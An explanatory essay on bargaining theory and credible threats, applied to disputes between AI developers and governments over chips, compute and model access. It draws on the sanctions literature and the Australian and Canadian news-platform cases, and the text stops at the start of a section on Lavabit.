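# Credible commitments by AI developers and states to withhold cooperation

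## What is leverage, and how does withholding cooperation create it?

Withholding cooperation means stopping, refusing or limiting something that another party wants and could otherwise get. In artificial intelligence (AI), this includes chips, computing time, access to models, permission to sell, and skilled work. No single firm or government controls all of these, so the organisations that build AI systems have to bargain with those that supply, buy and regulate them, and each can try to improve its terms by threatening to withhold what it controls. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US government had such a dispute in 2026. The United States and China have had similar disputes over chips and rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The theory relevant to these disputes predates AI and comes from the economics of bargaining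 and the study of trade as an instrument of state power.

### Who can withhold what

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips in data centres, together called compute. Few firms make the most advanced chips, and the governments that regulate them can block sales the firms want to make. Many developers rent compute from cloud companies, which own the data centres and can limit or end a customer's use.

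Developers are also suppliers. Most of their customers reach a model over a network, so a developer can close a customer's account. It can also leave the account open but stop providing updates, or decline to build a custom version, such as one for a ministry's classified systems. How much the customer loses depends partly on whether it already has a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. States can withhold contracts, export and operating licences, and access to their home markets. Employees can withhold their work, and with it know-how that nobody has written down.

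These positions overlap. A government that wants something from a developer can put pressure on it as a customer, by cancelling a contract, and also through the chipmakers the developer relies on.

A party may withhold something so that the other side lacks it, which is denial, or withhold it or threaten to in order to change what the other side does, which is coercion. A government is practicing denial if it bans the sale of advanced chips to a rival's army because it wants the army to have fewer chips, and would keep the ban whatever the army did. It is practicing coercion if it blocks the same chips until the rival lifts an export ban of its own. Denial succeeds if the chips fail to arrive, even if the rival changes no policy, but coercion that keeps the chips out for ten years has still failed if the rival's ban remains in place. Unlike denial, coercion also needs an assurance, a believable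 promise that the chips will flow again once the rival complies. A government that leaves its purpose unclear weakens its own coercion, because the rival cannot tell whether a concession would end the ban.

Coercion requires leverage, which is the power to change what a counterparty (the other side in a bargain or dispute) does by making refusal worse for it than agreement. The amount of leverage depends on what each side would be left with if they failed to agree.

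### Dividing the gains from a deal

Economists who study wage bargaining distinguish a party's disagreement payoff from its outside option. The disagreement payoff is what a party gets while the bargain remains unsettled, such as the strike pay workers live on while talks continue. *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining* (Barth, 1991), following earlier work, takes the outside option to be the best alternative open to a party that withdraws from the bargaining on its own. For striking workers, this might be a job at another firm.

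The standard account of how two parties divide the gains from a deal goes back to the mathematician John Nash in 1950. His solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, where each side's gain is its share minus its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without a deal (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, 1989).

Suppose that cooperation between a developer and a state is worth 100 to the two together, in money or some other unit they can divide. Without a deal, the developer gets 30 and the state gets 20. Nash's solution gives each side what it would have had without a deal plus half of the remaining 50, so the developer ends with 55 and the state with 45. If x is the developer's share, this split maximises the product of the two sides' gains, (x − 30) × (100 − x − 20).

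If the state finds another supplier that it can use while negotiating, its disagreement payoff rises from 20 to 50, leaving only 20 to share. Each side gets 10 on top of its disagreement payoff, so the developer ends up with 40 and the state with 60. The developer gets 15 less than before, even though nobody has made a threat.

Splitting the surplus in half rests on Nash's assumption that the bargainers are fully rational and equally skilled, which is an idealization of firms and governments. A second justification comes from *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986), which models two parties who take turns making offers. In one version, the parties have a reason to settle because they dislike delay; in the other, because the talks might break down. In both, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as that pressure becomes negligible. In the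 delay version, the split also depends on each party's patience. If the developer discounts future income at twice the state's rate, it gets a third of the surplus instead of half, and the original deal moves from 55 and 45 to roughly 47 and 53. A young company that needs revenue this quarter could easily be that much less patient than a ministry.

If the parties split the surplus equally, each receives half the total plus half the difference between its own disagreement payoff and the other side's. A party can therefore gain by lowering the other side's payoff as well as by raising its own. In this model, withholding cooperation creates leverage only if it lowers the other side's disagreement payoff by more than the withholding party's own. Suppose the state's 20 comes from an old contract that stays in force during the talks, and the developer suspends it. The state's disagreement payoff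 falls to 0, and the developer's falls from 30 to 20 because it forgoes 10 in fees. The developer's share of the total rises from 55 to 60, and the state's falls from 45 to 40. If the suspension had lowered the developer's disagreement payoff by 20, the split would have stayed at 55 and 45, and any larger loss would have worsened the developer's terms.

All this assumes that the state believes the suspension will last until the two sides settle. Binmore and colleagues warn that conclusions about chosen threats are meaningful only if the threats work as conditional commitments. Whether a real party can make its threat binding is a separate problem.

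### When an option to leave matters

The state could use its new supplier while continuing to negotiate. Often, though, a party can take its alternative only by ending negotiations permanently, perhaps because the rival supplier wants an exclusive contract or because the party's systems would be too expensive to move back.

A different rule applies to an option to leave. According to the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, which draws on the 1986 paper, the option has no effect on the deal unless it is worth more than its holder would get by staying. If it is worth more, the holder gets exactly the value of the option and the other side keeps the rest.

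In the earlier example, the disagreement payoffs are 30 for the developer and 20 for the state, and the deal gives them 55 and 45. Now the state can switch to a new supplier, but only by ending the talks for good. If the new supplier is worth 44 to the state, leaving is worse than accepting 45. The developer knows this, so the threat to leave isn't credible and the terms don't change. If the new supplier is worth 50, the state would rather leave than accept 45, so the developer has to offer 50 and keeps 50. An alternative worth 50 therefore lowers the developer's payoff by 15 if the state can use it during the talks, but by only 5 if the state must leave to get it.

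Intuitively, a party's bargaining strength comes from what it would actually do after refusing an offer. If it would make a counter-offer, its strength depends on what it earns while negotiations continue, and having the option to leave adds nothing if it would not use it.

This rule has some experimental support. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared it with the older practice of treating the outside option as the disagreement payoff, and reported that the rule predicted outcomes better. However, the experiment involved individual bargainers, so its results may not carry over to a dispute between a government and a company.

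The rule also assumes that a party can leave only after it has heard and refused an offer, so the counterparty always has a last chance to save the deal. The 1989 survey reports a variant by Avner Shaked in which a party can leave as soon as the other side has turned down its own offer. Several outcomes then become possible, and calling an offer "final" affects the terms in only some of them. Ultimatums with deadlines look more like Shaked's variant than like patient haggling. The source of the pressure to settle also matters. If the parties fear that an outside event will end the talks, then what each would have after such a breakdown serves as the disagreement payoff in Nash's calculation.

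Few parties can hold out for ever, and Barth shows that this makes the outside option partly relevant again. In his model a union and a firm divide a stream of income, the firm earns nothing during a strike, and the union's strike fund eventually runs out. In an example where the income is worth 100 and strike pay would be worth 20 in total if it never ended, a union whose members have no jobs available elsewhere would get 60 with an endless fund and 50 with no fund. If jobs elsewhere are worth 54, the union still gets 60 with an endless fund, but it gets 54 with no fund. If the fund lasts so long that a payment at its end is worth half as much as a payment today, the union gets 57, midway between the two. A developer living on its reserves after losing a large customer is in much the same position, and its counterparty will want to know how long the money will last and what the developer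 would do afterwards.

### Dependence and power between states

In the bargaining model, heavy dependence on a deal does not by itself weaken a party, because the other party may depend on the deal just as much. If both disagreement payoffs in the example are zero, neither the state nor the developer gets anything without a deal, and they split the 100 evenly. If the developer then cut the state off, each would lose 50. Heavy dependence exposes a party to pressure when the other party is less dependent, or when the supplier can interrupt the relationship for a while at little loss to itself. It also matters whether there are other suppliers, because a buyer can depend heavily on chips without depending on any one seller of them.

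In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1945) asked under what conditions, and through what policies, a state can use foreign trade as an instrument of power. His main answer, which he called the influence effect, relies on lopsided dependence. As the economist Barry Eichengreen explains it, a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. The suspended contract in the example above had to meet the same condition, but Hirschman applied it to whole economies, where the dependence builds up over years. The book got almost no attention when it was published, but Eichengreen now considers it the founding text of geoeconomics, the study of how states use economic ties for strategic ends.

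In Hirschman's account, states put pressure on their own trading partners. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look instead at networks that connect many countries at once, such as the systems that carry payment instructions and internet traffic. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to join where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or limit and penalise others' use of it (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from a position in a network.

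Their leading example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send one another payment instructions. European and American banks built it in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. In 1977 it had about 500 member firms in 22 countries. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and it had become a chokepoint that states could use.

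Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed the liberal theory of interdependence that Farrell and Newman criticise, doubted that hubs would confer such power. They expected dependence to be mutual and imbalances to shrink as new connections formed. The growth of SWIFT is evidence against that expectation in finance, but it is weaker evidence for goods in general. Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument commodities that have many sellers and need no shared infrastructure. They use two case histories, neither of which concerns AI, to test whether their argument is plausible.

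A state may be central to a network that other countries depend on and still be unable to cut them off. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States could cut off a country's banks only while its European allies agreed. Much of the world's internet traffic and online commerce ran through American firms and facilities, and the US government could legally obtain information from them. But in Farrell and Newman's account, it had no domestic institutions that would let it order other countries cut out of the network. It therefore could not make that threat, even though foreign users depended on the United States about as heavily as they did in finance. Governments can create the missing powers when they perceive a new danger from abroad, but companies and citizens at home often resist because the powers may next be used against them.

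## When is a threat to withhold credible?

The developer in the earlier example gained from suspending an old contract only because the state believed the suspension would last. A threat to withhold something in the future also works only if the target believes it, and the target has reason to doubt it because carrying it out usually hurts both sides.

Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) describes the sequence of moves that most models of economic coercion share. One party threatens to interrupt an exchange unless the other meets a demand. If the other party complies, the exchange continues. If it refuses, the threatener must either carry out the threat or back down. By then the threat has already failed, and a threatener that considers only its immediate losses may well prefer to back down.

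Let c be the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat, and b its loss from backing down. The threat is credible only if b is at least as large as c. Suppose a developer threatens to stop serving a ministry unless the ministry drops its demand for a custom model. The developer would lose 10 by cutting off this customer and 4 in standing by backing down. If the ministry refuses, the developer does better by backing down, so the threat is not credible and a ministry that knows the numbers will ignore it. Now suppose the developer has signed a contract with a third party under which it must pay 8 if it backs down. It would then lose 12 by backing down, more than the 10 it would lose by cutting off the ministry, and the threat is credible. The contract only increases the developer's loss from backing down, so it helps the developer only because the ministry no longer expects the developer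 to back down.

In practice the ministry would have to guess at these numbers. If it knew that the developer would lose 12 by retreating, but thought the developer was equally likely to lose any amount from 0 to 20 by carrying out the threat, the ministry would put the chance of a cut-off at 60%. Without the contract, it would put the chance at 20%.

### What the target compares

Let p be the chance of a cut-off if the ministry defies the threat, and q the chance if it complies. The ministry would lose L from a cut-off and K from complying itself. Its expected loss is therefore p × L if it defies the threat and K + q × L if it complies, so it complies only if (p − q) × L exceeds K.

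Suppose losing the service would cost the ministry L = 50, complying would cost it K = 20, and the probability of losing the service if it defies is p = 0.9. If compliance is sure to end the danger, then q, the probability of losing the service after complying, is 0. The ministry complies because doing so avoids an expected loss of 45 at a cost of 20. If it thinks q is 0.6, complying reduces its expected loss by only (0.9 − 0.6) × 50 = 15, so it defies. Even raising p to 1 would increase that reduction only to 20, which equals the cost of complying. The developer would do better to lower q, since with p at 0.9 any q below 0.5 is enough to make the ministry comply.

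A threat needs an assurance because a ministry that expects to lose the service anyway has no reason to make concessions to keep it. The ministry may suspect that the developer's real aim is denial, and it might also think that one concession will invite another demand. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) includes expectations of future conflict in a model of sanctions. A target that expects many more disputes with the same opponent worries that conceding now will weaken it in the next one, which raises K in the terms used here.

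The two requirements can also conflict. A developer with many other customers loses little by dropping the ministry, so c is low and the threat is easy to believe. But the developer would also lose little by dropping a ministry that had done everything it asked.

### Assurance from a state that is growing stronger

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine an extreme version of the assurance problem. They imagine that the United States is on course to build AI systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks, well ahead of other countries. Rivals might fear that the United States would use its advantage to end their independence, and might attack first to prevent this. They stress that such an advantage may be technically impossible, but think the fear of it could be dangerous anyway. The United States would then want to promise to leave its rivals alone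 even once it could overpower them.

They identify two obstacles. The promise has to hold after the state has become much stronger, when a penalty that looks large today may be trivial (the "power shift" problem). Governments and their aims also change, and rivals may expect a benign government to become more aggressive as it nears dominance (the "type shift" problem).

In the model, a promise backed by a penalty holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. This rule for assurances corresponds to the rule that b must be at least c. If an aggressive government would gain 100 from dominating its rivals, a loss of reputation worth 60 will not restrain it. Reputation may also matter less than usual here, because a state that dominates all others need not care much what they think, and its own voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary.

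Accepting a loss in advance works no better. Suppose a preventive war would inflict a loss of 40 on the United States. A restrained government, which has no wish to dominate anyone, would accept a loss of up to 40 to show its good intentions and avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 140, because it would avoid the war and also gain 100 afterwards. Rivals therefore learn nothing when a government accepts such a loss, because an aggressive government would accept any loss that a restrained one would.

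Patell and Guest see more promise in deposits that a state forfeits if it breaks its word. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a deposit small enough for Congress to accept might not deter a government with so much to gain. The United States might also be strong enough to take the chips back.

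Their conclusion is less bleak than these obstacles suggest. They think reassurance would take great policy effort and technical breakthroughs if rivals were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and abuse it. But if rivals are uncertain, as real governments would be, several weak measures together might keep their fear below the point at which they would go to war. Likewise, in the ministry's calculation, q has to fall far enough but need not reach zero. In an ordinary supply dispute, by contrast, a broken promise deprives the target of a service rather than its independence. Such disputes can still involve a milder shift in power. If a state asks a rival to close its own chip factories in return for steady supplies, compliance makes the rival more dependent and the promise more tempting to break.

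### Making retreat expensive

A threatener can raise b by caring about its reputation, because a party that backs down once may face more defiance later. The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that this argument is weaker than it looks. He imagined a chain store with branches in twenty towns, each with one possible competitor, and the competitors decide in turn whether to enter. The store earns 5 in a town where the competitor stays out, 2 where it shares the market with an entrant, and 0 where it starts a price war. Its only reason to fight an entrant is to deter later competitors. In the last town there are none left to deter, so the store will share the market and the competitor enters. Fighting in the second-to-last town can't change that, so the store will share the market there too, and that competitor also enters. The same reasoning runs back to the first town. Selten accepted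 the logic but did not think a sensible store would follow it, and he called the result a paradox.

In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that reputation regains its value if competitors think there is a small chance that the store prefers to fight. Even a store that would rather share the market then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing even once would reveal its preference. In Kreps and Wilson's model, suppose that the store faces twenty competitors in turn, that each would lose as much from a price war as it would gain from entering unopposed, and that keeping one out is worth more to the store than a fight costs. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the store prefers to fight is then enough to keep the first eleven out.

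Reputation does most to make a threat credible when the party making it expects many similar disputes. A cloud company with thousands of customers is in that position when it enforces its terms of use. A developer in dispute with its own government, as Anthropic was in 2026, may expect only a few comparable disputes, and other governments may see the developer's conduct in this one as weak evidence of how it would treat them.

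Public statements can raise b more quickly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished between leaders who tie their hands, by creating costs they will suffer if they don't follow through, and leaders who sink costs, by paying in advance for something such as a troop mobilisation. Public threats tie leaders' hands if voters punish them for backing down. Suppose the developer's chief executive promises staff and investors that the company will never build the custom model, and that breaking the promise would cost the company 7 in resignations and lost investment. Backing down then costs 11, and the threat becomes credible.

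Money that the developer has already spent changes neither b nor c. It can still persuade the ministry that the developer cares about the outcome, because a developer that cared little would not have spent it. Many real measures both persuade in this way and change b or c. For example, moving engineers from the ministry's project to other customers costs the developer money now and reduces what a later cut-off would cost.

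In Fearon's model, leaders can signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs, and they never bluff with either. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this carries a greater risk of war. For a party that threatens to withhold cooperation, the equivalent risk is a cut-off that neither side wanted, and it grows if the other side has also tied its hands.

Publicity also makes the target less willing to comply, an effect that Fearon's distinction leaves out. Drezner observes that governments prefer to hide from their own citizens and other countries that they have given in to a threat. A public threat makes giving in harder to hide and so raises K. If public embarrassment raised the ministry's cost of complying from 20 to 46, the ministry would defy even a threat with p = 0.9 and a perfect assurance, because its expected loss from defying would be only 45.

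With a contract, the developer can choose b in advance, as it did with the penalty of 8. But the third party that would receive the penalty can agree to reduce it. Once the ministry has defied the threat, the developer prefers a cut-off, which costs it 10, to retreat, which costs it 12, and a cut-off leaves the third party with nothing. If the third party settled for 5, retreat would cost the developer only 9, and both would gain. A ministry that expects this will ignore the contract. The penalty works only if its recipient cannot renegotiate in time, or wants the threat carried out more than it wants the money. English and American courts may also refuse to enforce a payment that they regard as punishment rather than compensation for a loss.

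### Giving up the decision

A threatener can pass the decision to someone who would find the threat easier to carry out, instead of making it harder for itself to back down. Thomas Schelling, the economist who brought game theory into the study of deterrence, gave the classic account of this idea. *Introduction* (Reiter 2025) recounts that the United States after 1945 had to persuade others that it would go to war for distant interests, and that Schelling proposed that states could make such commitments believable by tying their own hands.

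A legislature might, for example, order an agency to stop export licences whenever a rival crosses a stated line. Exporters would bear most of the lost sales, while officials who ignored the order would be breaking the law, so the agency has a low c and a high b. Some American sanctions already work roughly this way. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes laws under which officials review each year whether other countries are engaged in nuclear proliferation, drug trafficking or support for terrorism. States can also act through international bodies. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) applies Fearon's distinction to these bodies, treating commitment and costly signalling as two ways they might influence what states do.

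Delegation may not bind a party, because it can often take back the power it hands over. A legislature can amend its law, and many sanctions laws let the president waive the sanctions. Delegation can also weaken the assurance that the ban will end if the rival complies. If the agency has no authority to restore licences, the rival expects the ban to continue whatever it does.

An automatic trigger goes further by imposing the punishment unless someone acts to stop it. Patell and Guest cite the "snapback" in UN Security Council Resolution 2231 of 2015, which accompanied the nuclear agreement with Iran. A participant in the agreement could notify the Council of serious non-performance, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto such a resolution. Britain, France and Germany used the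 procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned the following month, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The trigger had made the threat very hard to stop, but Iran still did not meet the European demands. A high p is not enough if the target considers compliance harmful enough.

Automatic triggers can also misfire. Patell and Guest consider a switch that would cut the power to American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike, and note that an adversary might fake the signal. A trigger that cuts off a customer carries the same risk. If a faulty report can set it off, the customer may lose the service even after complying, so q rises along with p. A power to override the trigger would protect against mistakes, but it would also let the threatener back down.

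### Withholding in small steps

Schelling also suggested dividing a large threat into a series of small ones. The original threat was not credible because the developer would lose 10 from a complete cut-off but only 4 from backing down. Suppose it can instead withdraw five services one at a time, losing 2 each time. If it ties each withdrawal to a separate demand, and would lose 4 in standing each time it failed to follow through, all five threats are credible.

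The method works less well if the developer breaks the punishment into steps but not the demand. The developer then loses 4 in standing only once, when it gives up. If it expected the ministry to hold out to the end, it would compare that 4 with the full loss of 10 and never begin. After three steps, however, it would have only 4 more to lose by continuing, and it would be willing to finish. The early steps are therefore worth taking only if there is a fair chance that the ministry will yield to them. A gradual cut-off also gives the ministry time to find other suppliers, so L may have fallen a good deal by the last step.

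### How often do threats of sanctions work?

The largest body of evidence on threats to withhold concerns economic sanctions between states. For a long time, researchers mainly studied sanctions that governments had actually imposed. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott assembled the best-known collection of cases. They scored each case on how far the target moved towards the sender's goal and how much the sanctions contributed, multiplied the two scores, and counted any result above a fixed level as a success. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* reports that they found 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or just over a third.

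In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Pape accepted only five of the 40 successes claimed in the original study, which lowers the success rate to about 4%. In his view, the direct or indirect use of force had settled 18 of the others, and in eight the target had never made the concession. He excluded another six as trade disputes. Elliott defended the original study the following year, and Pape replied in the same journal with *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

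Much of the gap between Hufbauer's 34% success rate and Pape's 4% comes from how they defined success. Hufbauer and his co-authors counted cases where sanctions contributed to a result, while Pape counted only those where sanctions achieved it without force. Baldwin considered whether optimists and pessimists about sanctions were simply talking about different things. Pape's definition is more relevant to a party that is thinking of withholding chips or model access and has no army behind it, but he excluded trade disputes, which are the cases that most resemble a commercial quarrel.

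Drezner's objection, which applies to both counts, is that a study of imposed sanctions misses many of the successes. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions, and believes they are coming, should concede before they start, so the threats that governments carry out are mostly the ones that have failed. Only five of the 116 cases Drezner counted in the Hufbauer collection, about 4%, ended at the threat stage.

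To find the missing cases, Drezner used three existing collections of American demands, on trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection. US law sets out a procedure for making threats in these fields, so the threats leave a public record. He counted a case as a success only if the target had carried out the change it had promised. Of the 195 cases, 69% ended without sanctions, and the United States got substantial concessions in 66.7% of those. It got them in 41.7% of the cases where it imposed sanctions.

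This comparison fits Drezner's argument but does not show that credible threats work better than doubtful ones. His figures can be rearranged to show the outcomes of all the threats in each field, and how often the United States followed through when it won no substantial concession.

| Subject of the US demand | Cases | Substantial concession before any sanctions | Sanctions imposed where there was no such concession |
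|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 86 | 40 (47%) | 15 of 46 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 33 | 15 (45%) | 7 of 18 (39%) |
| Environment | 76 | 35 (46%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |

The United States carried out almost all of its environmental threats but only a third of its trade threats, yet the share of targets that gave in early was nearly the same. The stakes differed between the two fields, and the United States may sometimes have dropped a threat because it was satisfied with a minor concession. Even so, a record of following through does not seem to have been enough to convince new targets. Elizabeth DeSombre, who collected the environmental cases, gave an explanation that Drezner reports. Many targets changed their behaviour within days of the first sanctions, when they realised the threat was not a bluff.

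The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) project began from the same suspicion that researchers had been missing successful threats. Its staff searched news archives for cases in which a state threatened or imposed economic restrictions to change another state's policy, wrote a summary of each, and had coders classify the outcome. They closed a case if a threat went unmentioned for a year. The version of the dataset that Morgan and colleagues describe covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 and only threatened them in the other 567.

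The success rate here also depends heavily on definitions. It is 27.2% if success means the target at least partly gave in and unknown outcomes count as failures. It is 56% if negotiated settlements also count as successes and unknown outcomes are excluded. On the broader definition, 262 of the 576 successes came at the threat stage and 314 came after sanctions had begun.

These figures support a weaker version of Drezner's argument. A study of imposed sanctions alone would have missed 45% of the successes. But his reasoning implies that most successes should come before sanctions start, and in TIES most came afterwards. If all 262 early successes belong to the threat-only cases, about 46% of threats that were never carried out succeeded, compared with 37% of imposed sanctions. That gap is much smaller than in the American data. Both datasets omit threats that governments made and settled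 in private, and including them could widen the gap.

Researchers have also used TIES to test the reasoning behind the credibility condition. In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) model a sender that does not know whether the target would give in once sanctions began. A target that would give in sometimes holds out in the hope that the sender will back down, and the sender sometimes imposes sanctions to discourage this. That would explain why governments sometimes carry out threats even though both sides would have preferred to settle. The model also implies that threats should succeed more often when sanctions would cost the sender little (low c) and when the sender cares more about the issue.

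Morgan and Kobayashi found no support for these predictions. Senders and targets seemed to pay very little attention to each other, at least in the ways the model requires. This is awkward for the bargaining approach, especially because Morgan had helped develop the model. The two researchers suggest that future work look instead at how governments enforce sanctions law and how firms adjust to it.

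Other work on TIES supports the theory more. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* found that threats worked much better when sanctions would cost the target more, as the target's condition implies. Threats also did better relative to imposed sanctions when the two states were less uncertain about each other and when leaders would lose more domestically by backing down. However, the study inferred this domestic loss from how democratic a country was, which is a rough measure of what any particular leader would lose. The evidence that L matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that targets work out b and c.

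### News and search in Australia and Canada

Disputes between technology companies and governments offer a closer comparison with AI developers, but there have been few. In 2021 Australia was preparing a law that could force Google and Facebook (now Meta) to negotiate payments to news publishers, with an arbitrator setting the price if talks failed. Google told a Senate committee in January that it would have no real choice but to withdraw its search engine from Australia if the draft became law unchanged. Facebook had warned that it would stop Australians from sharing news.

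Google did not carry out its threat to withdraw its search engine, and in February it signed agreements with large Australian publishers. Facebook blocked news on 18 February, and by mistake it also blocked pages belonging to health departments and emergency services. Five days later it agreed to restore news in return for amendments to the bill. The amendments required the government to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it, and to give it notice. Parliament passed the amended law that week.

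Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. Meta began to block news on Facebook and Instagram in August, and the block was still in place two years later. Google announced that it would remove links to Canadian news when the law took effect in December. In November it agreed to pay publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year, and the links stayed.

The difference in costs partly explains which threats the companies carried out. Leaving the Australian search market would have cost Google an entire national business and perhaps handed it to Microsoft, which publicly offered to expand there. Meta had less to lose by removing news, which by its own account made up only a few per cent of what users saw on Facebook, so the cost of carrying out its threat (c) was low. The cost of backing down (b) was higher, because under the Canadian law Meta would have had to pay publishers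 every year if it kept carrying news and would owe nothing if it stopped. Because b exceeded c, Meta's threat was credible without a contract or public vow.

The Canadian government did not give in, even though the threat was credible. Its law had already passed, and repealing it under pressure from a foreign company would have hurt the government. The block mainly harmed publishers and readers, so the government's L may have been modest. Australia's bill was still before parliament when the block began, so the government could end the block by amending the bill, which kept K low.

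Australia's settlement also shows how an assurance can run out. The government had not applied the law to either company, though it still could if they stopped paying. The companies' agreements with publishers were for fixed terms, and in March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its own.

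## How can a commitment to exit or refuse remove the other side's leverage?

A party can make its threat credible by giving up its freedom to back down, and the party it threatens can likewise give up its freedom to comply.

The argument for committing to exit or refuse is that pressure works by changing what a developer chooses. A developer gives in to a state because it would rather comply than be punished. If the state can see that the developer can't comply, punishment won't bring compliance. Punishment usually harms the state too, so a state that cares only about compliance will not punish.

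This reasoning depends on conditions that may not hold. The state has to see the commitment, and the developer must have no way to undo it. The developer also has to act before the state has committed itself to punishing. Finally, the state must want to punish only to gain compliance, and not for another purpose such as warning other companies.

### Strength from having no choice

Two bargainers usually have a range of terms that both prefer to no deal, and each knows the other would give way within that range if it had to. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a side can win by visibly destroying its own ability to give way. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in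 total, so he would rather walk away. A seller who would accept $16,000 then has to take it or keep the house. The buyer is telling the truth when he says he won't pay more, because the bet has changed his incentives.

The third party could still release the buyer from the bet, the same weakness as in the developer's penalty contract. An agent may be harder to move. If a board authorises its agent to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the agent can't pay more. But the seller can use these tactics too. If the buyer and seller post binding offers and the letters cross, they have committed themselves to different prices and there is no sale.

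Schelling advises someone who expects a threat to do the forbidden thing, or commit to doing it, before the other side commits to the threat. His everyday examples include trucks with signs warning that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. A compulsory secret ballot protects voters in the same way, because a voter who can't prove how he voted can't sell his vote, and nobody can usefully threaten him over it.

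*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling's writings on bargaining rely on microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War, and that they misrepresent the disputes over Cuba and Vietnam he used as illustrations. This criticism matters for commitments to refuse, which work only if the opponent recognises that punishment will gain it nothing. An angry government, or one that has misread the commitment, may punish anyway.

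### One dispute in three versions

Suppose a state demands that a developer build a custom model for its police. The developer would lose 40 by complying. If it refuses and the state cancels its contracts as punishment, the developer loses 60 and the state loses 15.

If the state binds itself first, it gets the developer to comply. It announces that it will punish a refusal, and would then lose 20 in standing if it retreated. It would lose only 15 by punishing, so the threat is credible. The developer complies because it would lose 40 by complying and 60 by refusing.

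If the developer binds itself first, visibly and permanently, the result reverses. The state has announced nothing yet, so it can drop the demand without losing anything. It would lose 15 by punishing the developer and gain nothing, so it drops the demand. The developer loses only what it spent on making the commitment. If the developer had bound itself after the state's announcement, the state would have punished it to avoid losing 20, and the developer would have lost 60.

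Suppose the developer again binds itself first, but punishing it would deter other firms from refusing, which is worth 25 to the state. The state loses 15 by punishing and gains 25, so it punishes the developer even though it knows the developer will never comply. The developer loses 60. It would have lost only 40 by complying, but its commitment ruled that out.

A developer will rarely know how much the state cares about deterring other firms. Suppose that without a commitment, the developer expects to give in and lose 40. If it commits, the state might punish it as a warning to others, and it would then lose 60. If the chance of punishment is r, its average loss from committing is 60 × r, which is less than 40 only if r is below two-thirds. If the loss from punishment were 120, r would have to be below one-third.

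Governments often consider other firms when deciding whether to punish one that refuses. A ministry with hundreds of suppliers has a reputation to protect. Whether the US government was making an example of Anthropic became an issue in their 2026 dispute. If one firm escapes a demand by binding itself, others have a reason to do the same, so the state gains more by punishing the first.

### Refusing, leaving and being unable to comply

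A commitment to refuse increases the loss from complying. In the example, it works only if it raises the developer's loss from complying from 40 to more than 60. A public pledge is enough if the developer would lose another 25 by breaking it. If breaking the pledge would add only 15, the developer still complies and loses 55, which is worse than having made no pledge. The state can also respond with a larger punishment. If it can inflict a loss of 80, the pledge that adds 25 fails too.

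No punishment, however large, can make a developer provide something it is unable to provide. Real inability is therefore a stronger commitment than a pledge that would be damaging to break, but it also prevents the developer from accepting a better offer later. A state that expects the developer to give up the ability may order it not to.

An exit option caps the state's leverage without removing it, as the rule for outside options implies. Suppose the developer can leave the state's market and sell elsewhere, at a total cost of 30. The state can no longer make it lose 60, because the developer would leave first. A demand that costs the developer 40 now fails, but one that costs it 25 still succeeds. The cap depends on the developer being out of the state's reach once it has left, and the state may still be able to fine the company or prosecute its executives.

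*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) examines how customers and members respond when a firm or organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). The possibility of exit can give complaints more weight, but the people who leave first are often those who care most about quality and would have complained loudest. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks. Public money covered the railways' losses, and their most demanding customers had stopped complaining and switched to trucks.

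A government may be glad to lose its most reluctant supplier, especially if more willing ones remain. Hirschman argued that loyalty, by delaying exit, gives voice (attempts to change an organization from within) time to work. He placed boycotts between exit and voice because boycotters leave but promise to return if the policy changes. A developer that has left for good can't make that promise, so its exit protects it from pressure but also ends its own leverage.

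### Lavabit and Silent Circle

Lavabit, an American email company owned by Ladar Levison, is reputed to have closed in 2013 rather than surrender its users' data. Judge Agee's opinion for the federal appeals court, *In re* (2014), gives a different order of events.

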